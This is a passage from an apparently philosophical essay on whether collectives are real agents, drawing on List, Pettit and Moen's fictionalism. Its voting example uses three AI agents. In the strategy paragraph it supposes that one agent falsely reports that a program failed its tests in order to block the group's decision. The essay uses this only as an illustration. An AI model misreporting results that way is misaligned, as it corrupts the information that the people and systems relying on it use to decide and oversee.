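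The members do exactly the same things in both admissible worlds, so attributing G yields equally good predictions in the world with a collective and in the world without one. If successful prediction is all it takes for an attribution to be correct, attributing G is therefore correct in both worlds or in neither.

An interpretivist can accept this by taking the attribution to be about the agents together rather than a further thing. It can then be determinately correct to say that the agents are pursuing G together, even though it is indeterminate whether there is a collective. Whether the collective exists makes no difference to prediction, but it does affect how many things there are and whom the official can hold answerable. She can sanction each of the agents, but she would then be holding the members answerable, not the collective.

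Alternatively, an interpretivist can say that there is a collective agent whenever treating the agents as one predicts their behaviour well enough. If it clearly does, it is settled that there is a collective, so the world without one was never admissible. If the predictions are only borderline good enough, it may again be unsettled whether the collective exists. But the interpretivist has to explain how our success in predicting some agents could bring a further object into existence. It is easier to believe that successful prediction shows how the agents are organized.

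Lars Moen doubts that attributing agency to groups helps us predict and explain what they do. He argues that List and Pettit don't fully appreciate how group members interact strategically. He doesn't deny that we may be right to hold some groups responsible, so the official could accept his argument and still hold the collective answerable.

### Are group agents fictions?

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, defends a strong realism about group agents. He rejects three views: that we speak only metaphorically when we say a group wants something, that the agency we ascribe to a group really belongs to some individual or set of individuals, and that we could explain the social world just as well without group agents.

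List and Pettit's main reason for realism is that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose three AI agents have to decide whether to run a program, and all accept that they should run it if and only if it has passed its tests and they have permission.

| | Has it passed its tests? | Do we have permission? | Should we run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
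| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the group adopts the majority's answer to every question, its judgements are inconsistent. It can avoid this by voting only on the tests and on permission, then drawing its conclusion from the results. It then runs the program, although most members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit take such cases to show that a group which acts rationally over time must form attitudes that we can't simply infer from its members' attitudes.

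The same example illustrates Moen's point about strategy. If agent 2 cares more about stopping the program than about giving its honest opinion, it can say that the program has failed its tests. The majority then says no to the first question, and the program doesn't run. To predict this, we have to know what agent 2 wants. Once we know what every member wants and how they vote, the group's own judgement may add nothing to the prediction. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) develops a fictionalist alternative to List and Pettit's realism.

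Pettit can reply that we could also predict a person's movements from the states of her neurons, and this doesn't make her a fiction. But the comparison is not exact, because a group's members have goals and neurons don't. It is much harder to show that we need a group's goals in an explanation when its members' goals can already explain everything.

Even if Pettit is right, his argument doesn't settle whether a half-formed group exists, because agents that have just begun to exchange messages may have no stable way of reaching judgements as a group. On the fictionalist view, the official was never dealing with an object whose existence was unsettled, and she can ask only whether it is useful to speak as if there were a collective.
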